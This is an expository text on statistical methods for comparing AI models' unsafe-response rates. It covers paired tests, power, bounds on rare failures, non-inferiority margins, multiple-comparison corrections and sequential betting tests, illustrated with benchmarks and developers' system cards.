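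All three methods assume that prompts are independent, so their agreement on the 200 prompts isn't evidence that the assumption holds. Clustering the prompts by the ten families from the earlier example widens Miller's interval to between −1.6 and 15.6 points and the odds ratio's interval to between 0.8 and 9.3, so both now include no difference. In the Bayesian model with independent prompts, the probability that A has the higher unsafe rate is 99.5%. A rough calculation with the clustered standard error and a flat prior lowers it to about 95%, which is probably still too high because there are only ten families.

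The Bayesian probability also depends on whether the prior allows the models to be equally safe, which the prior above does not. Suppose instead that the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that discordant pairs are equally likely to go either way, and otherwise considers every possible share of discordant pairs going against A equally plausible. A 22-to-8 split has a probability of 0.55% if the models are equally safe and 3.2% if they aren't, which is 5.9 times as high. The split therefore reduces the probability that the models are equally safe from 50% to 14%. If 90% of a laboratory's changes have no effect on safety, the same data reduce the probability of no effect only from 90% to 60%, although the p-value is still 0.016.

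## Rare failures, repeated testing and claims of no difference

When two models rarely fail, few prompts make one fail and not the other, so most comparisons find no significant difference. Developers often report this as "no regression". Whether the test supports that claim depends on how large a regression it could have missed.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. Let u be the share of prompts on which only model A's response is unsafe, v the share on which only model B's is, and d = u − v the difference in unsafe rates. For 80% power at the 0.05 level, McNemar's test needs about

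n = [1.96√(u + v) + 0.84√(u + v − d²)]² / d²

independent prompts. The first square root is the standard deviation of a single paired difference if the models are equally safe, and the second is the standard deviation if they differ by d. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

Suppose A is unsafe on 2% of prompts and B on 1%. If A alone fails on 1.5% of prompts (u) and B alone fails on 0.5% (v), the formula gives about 1,570 prompts. A set of that size would typically contain 24 prompts where only A fails and 8 where only B fails. If the models fail independently, u is 1.98% and v is 0.98%, and the number rises to about 2,320 because the extra disagreements only add noise. If B fails only where A does, about 780 prompts are enough. The exact version of the test needs a few per cent more. If the prompts come in families, the evaluator has to multiply the number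 by the design effect, so a design effect of 2.6 turns 1,570 prompts into about 4,100.

Halving both unsafe rates doubles the number of prompts needed. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur calculates that distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model if each model gets its own list. A shared list would need about 3,140 prompts if u is 0.75% and v is 0.25%. In Kaur's simulations of separate lists, the widely used AdvBench (520 prompts) has only a 23% chance of detecting this difference, and HarmBench (400 prompts), also widely used, has a 19% chance.

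A short list also inflates the differences that the test detects. With 200 prompts and true rates of 2% and 1%, the exact test has less than 4% power. It needs at least a 6-to-0 split to reach significance, so any significant result in the right direction shows a gap of 3 points or more, even though the true gap is 1 point.

Large tests can detect much smaller differences. *Safety Game* (2025), which compares methods of choosing among a model's possible answers, uses a test with 11,435 questions for this reason. If two methods disagree on 10% of the questions, a test of that size can detect a difference of about 0.8 percentage points with 80% power.

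### When nobody sees a failure

A model that passes every test prompt may still sometimes give unsafe responses. If its true unsafe rate is p, the chance of no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 520 prompts with no failures, the upper bound is still 0.57%, or one unsafe response in 174.

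If two models both pass all 520 prompts, there are no discordant pairs and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. One model could still have a true failure rate of 1 in 200 while the other's is zero.

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether a model's unsafe rate is p or half of p. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

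[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The table applies this to four rates.

| Higher rate, p | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure at that rate | Clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds of p by | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

A list the size of AdvBench can therefore give good evidence against a 1% unsafe rate but almost none against a rate of one in 10,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The required evidence also depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, a clean result has to divide the odds by 100. That takes 915 prompts when p is 1% and more than 92,000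 when p is 0.01%.

A single failure can count in a model's favour. A 1% failure rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and a 0.5% rate between two and three, so seeing only one supports the lower rate. When the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure supports the higher rate, and does so more strongly than zero failures would support the lower one.

These figures compare p with half of p, two rates that are hard to tell apart in any case. If the alternative is that the model never fails, 520 prompts without a failure would divide the odds of a 0.1% failure rate by 1.7 instead of 1.3. That is still weak evidence, so changing the alternative doesn't make small tests informative about rare failures.

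Improving the attack can provide more evidence about a model's safety than adding prompts to a fixed list. Suppose a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a failure, to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign would break an acceptable model 85% of the time, an unsuccessful campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. The evaluator has to measure the 90% on a model known to be unsafe, and must count the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts the attacker sends.

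These calculations apply only to prompts like those on the list. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmarks' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

### "No significant difference" and "no less safe"

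Suppose a developer tests an update on 200 prompts. The new model alone fails on six of them, and the old model alone fails on three. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.51, so the difference is far from significant. Miller's paired formula gives an approximate 95% interval for the change in the unsafe rate, from 1.4 percentage points better to 4.4 points worse. If the old model's unsafe rate was about 4%, the data are compatible with the update having doubled it.

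With 2,000 prompts and a 60-to-30 split, the same rates would give a p-value of about 0.002. A developer who wants to report "no significant regression" can therefore make that outcome more likely by testing on fewer prompts.

Results near the threshold are also easy to misread. Latif and colleagues compared the final answers of Qwen3 8B with thinking on and off. They reported p = 0.0535 from the exact test and a bootstrap interval for the rise in unsafe answers that lay just above zero. Calling the two modes equally safe based on the p-value alone would ignore the interval, which suggests an increase.

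To support the claim that an update is "no less safe", the developer needs a non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least a fixed amount, the non-inferiority margin. The developer rejects this hypothesis if the upper end of the confidence interval for how much worse the new model is falls below the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the update in the example fails the test because the interval extends to 4.4 points worse. The update isn't significantly worse either, so the result is inconclusive.

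On a very long list of prompts, by contrast, the new model can be both significantly worse than the old one and non-inferior to it. Suppose that, out of 20,000 prompts, only the new model fails on 120 and only the old model fails on 60. The new model's failure rate is then significantly higher, with a confidence interval for the difference of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Because that whole interval is below 1 point, the new model is also non-inferior if the margin is 1 point.

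If two models are equally safe but their results differ on a share ψ of prompts, a non-inferiority test with margin ε needs about 7.85ψ/ε² prompts for 80% power. In the example, where ψ is 4.5%, that is about 880 prompts for a margin of 2 percentage points and 3,500 for a margin of 1 point.

If both models get the same result on every prompt, the usual interval has a standard error of zero, so the new model would pass the non-inferiority test after only ten prompts. The evaluator can instead use the 3/n upper bound on the share of prompts where only the new model fails. A margin of 1 percentage point then requires at least 300 prompts.

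An equivalence test also rules out a large improvement, which matters when a change is supposed to have no effect. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) applies one to a technique that speeds up a model by having a smaller model draft its text. For one form of the technique, McNemar's tests on three pairs of models gave p-values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625. The last two are what the exact test gives when results differ on two prompts, split 2 to 0, or on four, split 3 to 1. Those are too few for any split to be significant. The equivalence tests provide stronger evidence, since 25 of 27 comparisons passed with a margin of 3 points in either direction. The two that didn't pass were on tests of ability, and both had an observed difference of zero. A 3-point margin is still wide for failures that occur 1% of the time, since it would allow the rate to rise to 4%.

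### Who should fix the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, requires setting the margin before anyone sees the data. It bases the margin on the smallest difference that matters in practice or on a tolerance already stated, and it cites the US Food and Drug Administration's similar rule for drug trials. Its own margin for accuracy is 2 points, which it describes as the smallest its paired comparisons can show. Users for whom a wrong action is especially harmful should choose a smaller margin.

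A developer shouldn't set the margin alone, because a wide margin makes a release easier to approve. The people who bear the risk or are accountable for it, such as customers or a regulator, should decide, with advice from someone who knows how often each kind of request occurs. They may want a different margin for each harm, since one extra insult per 100 prompts matters less than one extra weapon recipe. If the available prompts are too few to test the chosen margin, the developer needs to add prompts rather than widen the margin, which would defeat its purpose.

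The margin should also apply to comparisons with a fixed reference model. If each of five updates is 0.9 points worse than the version before it, every update could pass with a margin of 1 point, and the fifth would be 4.5 points worse than the original.

### Regressions in system cards

OpenAI's 2026 system cards make several claims of this kind. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) is the most explicit about its method. It compares the model with GPT-5.3 Instant using an exact paired McNemar test, and defines "comparable" as not significantly different. The new model did significantly worse on gore and sexual content. The unsafe rate also rose from 9.6% to 17.3% on hate and from zero to 5.7% on extremism, but these rises were not significant. The card does not give sample sizes beside the scores.

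The extremism scores in OpenAI's cards from April to August all match whole numbers of failures on a list of 53 prompts. If the list has 53 prompts, a 5.7% failure rate means three failures. GPT-5.3 Instant had none, so the two models differed on three prompts, all in its favor, which gives p = 0.25.

In the April card for GPT-5.5, the unsafe rate on extremism rose from zero to 7.5%. On 53 prompts, that would mean the new model failed four that the old model passed, which gives a p-value of 0.125. OpenAI wrote in the card that regressions were not significant "for most categories", but did not name a test or a sample size beside the claim. If the old model passed all 53 prompts, the new one would have to fail at least six (11%) for the exact test to show a significant regression. Four failures in 53 are compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 18%.

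The rise on hate may have had little to do with safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, gives both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant perfect scores on hate. OpenAI warns that its models, graders and datasets change between cards. It had also traced a similar fall in GPT-5.5's score to requests for translations, which didn't break its rules. A longer list might have made the May result significant without revealing a problem like that.

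In the August update, the share of safe responses to prompts about eating disorders for users under 18 was 63.5% for the previous ChatGPT model and 80.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI mentions gains in other categories but says it observed no significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models. If that statement covers eating disorders, the test failed to detect a 17-point improvement and could equally have missed a regression of the same size. OpenAI does report significant regressions for GPT-5.6 Sol on gore, on sexual content and in simulated conversations about self-harm. In the self-harm conversations, the share of unsafe messages rose from 3.3% to 9.9%.

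For its bias test, OpenAI instead inferred that there was no meaningful difference from the overlap between the models' confidence intervals. This inference is a common mistake. In the 200-prompt example with a 22-to-8 split, the separate intervals overlap (17% to 29% for A and 11% to 21% for B), but the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses a stricter screen for one set of results. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in recent ChatGPT conversations and compared them with simulated replies from GPT-5.5. It used a two-sided Fisher exact test (a test for two separate groups) with a cut-off of 0.1 and no correction for multiple comparisons. The cut-off and the lack of correction both make a regression easier to flag. With this test, OpenAI found a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. For image inputs,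 the card again calls the regressions "not statistically significant" without naming a test.

Publishing counts lets readers check such claims. In an appendix to the Astra system card, OpenAI compares GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol on 50,319 simulated coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 42 times for GPT-6 Sol and 66 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each flag was on a different task, the exact McNemar p-value would be about 0.03, and any overlap between the models would make it smaller. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level. The 3/n upper bound on the rate of such flags is about 6 in 100,000 tasks for each model, assuming the tasks are independent.

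Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. That result, from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses per prompt, so these counts don't show what share of the responses was harmful.

### Many comparisons at once

A developer who tests 20 categories at the 0.05 level has up to a 64% chance of at least one false positive if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The Holm procedure gives the same protection but detects more real differences:

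1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, until the largest is multiplied by 1.
3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match. Cap all values at 1.
4. Reject every null hypothesis with an adjusted value of 0.05 or less.

This procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. Suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true one, at least k hypotheses remain, so it multiplies that p-value by at least k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of their k p-values to be at or below 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

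In BioDisclose, Zhu and colleagues applied the Holm procedure to ten comparisons among five systems. The five smallest adjusted p-values were all below 0.001. The table shows the other five, with unadjusted values calculated from the published adjusted ones.

| Pair | Unadjusted p | Multiplied by | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0004 | 5 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | 0.0055 | 4 | 0.022 |
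| Claude and GPT | 0.012 | 3 | 0.036 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.0205 | 2 | 0.041 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.056 | 1 | 0.056 |

Nine of the ten differences are significant. With the Bonferroni correction, only six would be.

The bootstrap interval for Gemini and DeepSeek, −24.0 to −0.4 points, excludes zero even though the adjusted p-value is above 0.05. The Holm procedure multiplied this pair's p-value by 1 because it is the largest of the ten, so the adjustment didn't cause the disagreement. An interval wide enough to allow for all ten comparisons would include zero.

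Corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms but make real regressions harder to detect. They therefore suit a claim that one model is safer than another, but not a claim that nothing got worse. To claim that an update is no less safe in any of eight categories, a developer should require it to pass a non-inferiority test in each one. These tests need no correction, because the update must pass all of them. They do need more prompts, because if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, an equally safe update passes all eight only 17% of the time.

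### Testing while results arrive

Red-team tests can be expensive, so an evaluator may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly makes false positives more common, because each check is another chance to get one. If an evaluator tests at the 0.05 level after every 20% of a long list of prompts and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate is about 14%. With unlimited prompts and unlimited checks, a significant result is eventually almost certain even if the models are equally safe.

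One solution is to plan the checks in advance and use a stricter p-value cut-off. For five equally spaced checks, a cut-off of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false positive rate near 5%. Another solution is a betting test, which allows a check after every prompt.

The evaluator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets on each discordant pair before seeing it. Suppose the evaluator always bets half the current capital that the pair will go against A. The capital is then multiplied by 1.5 if the pair goes against A and by 0.5 if it goes against B. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so the evaluator can't expect to gain. The evaluator concludes that A is less safe if the capital ever reaches 20.

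If the models are equally safe, the chance that the evaluator's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose the evaluator stops betting once it does. The expected capital is still 1. Because the capital can never be negative, reaching 20 more than 5% of the time would push its expected value above 1. This holds however many prompts the evaluator planned to use, so the evaluator can add prompts after a disappointing result.

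With 11 pairs against A and 1 against B, the capital is 1.5¹¹ × 0.5, or 43, which passes the threshold of 20. With 10 against A and 2 against B, it is 14, which is below the threshold, although the capital would have passed 20 earlier if the first eight pairs had all gone against A. An exact McNemar test planned for exactly 12 discordant pairs would have given p = 0.039 for the 10-to-2 split, so being able to stop at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. The earlier example's 22-to-8 split gives a capital of 29 and passes.

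This version bets in only one direction. An evaluator who wants to detect a difference either way can put half the capital on each model. The 11-to-1 split then gives about 22 and still passes, but the 22-to-8 split gives only 15 and fails.

Staking half the capital on each discordant pair works best if 75% of those pairs go against A. If the true share is below about 63%, the capital tends to shrink as the test continues, and a smaller stake would do better. The evaluator may change the stake based on the results so far, but has to set each bet before seeing the next pair.

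The test assumes that, when the models are equally safe, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, whatever happened on the earlier pairs. Prompt families break this assumption. If A has one weakness and the next eight prompts are rewordings of the request that exposes it, that weakness alone can push the capital past 20. The evaluator can instead place one bet per family, on which model gives more unsafe responses to its prompts. Prompt order can also push the capital past 20 if the list starts with A's weakest subject, even if the models are equally safe on average. Drawing each prompt or family at random from the target population avoids this ordering problem.
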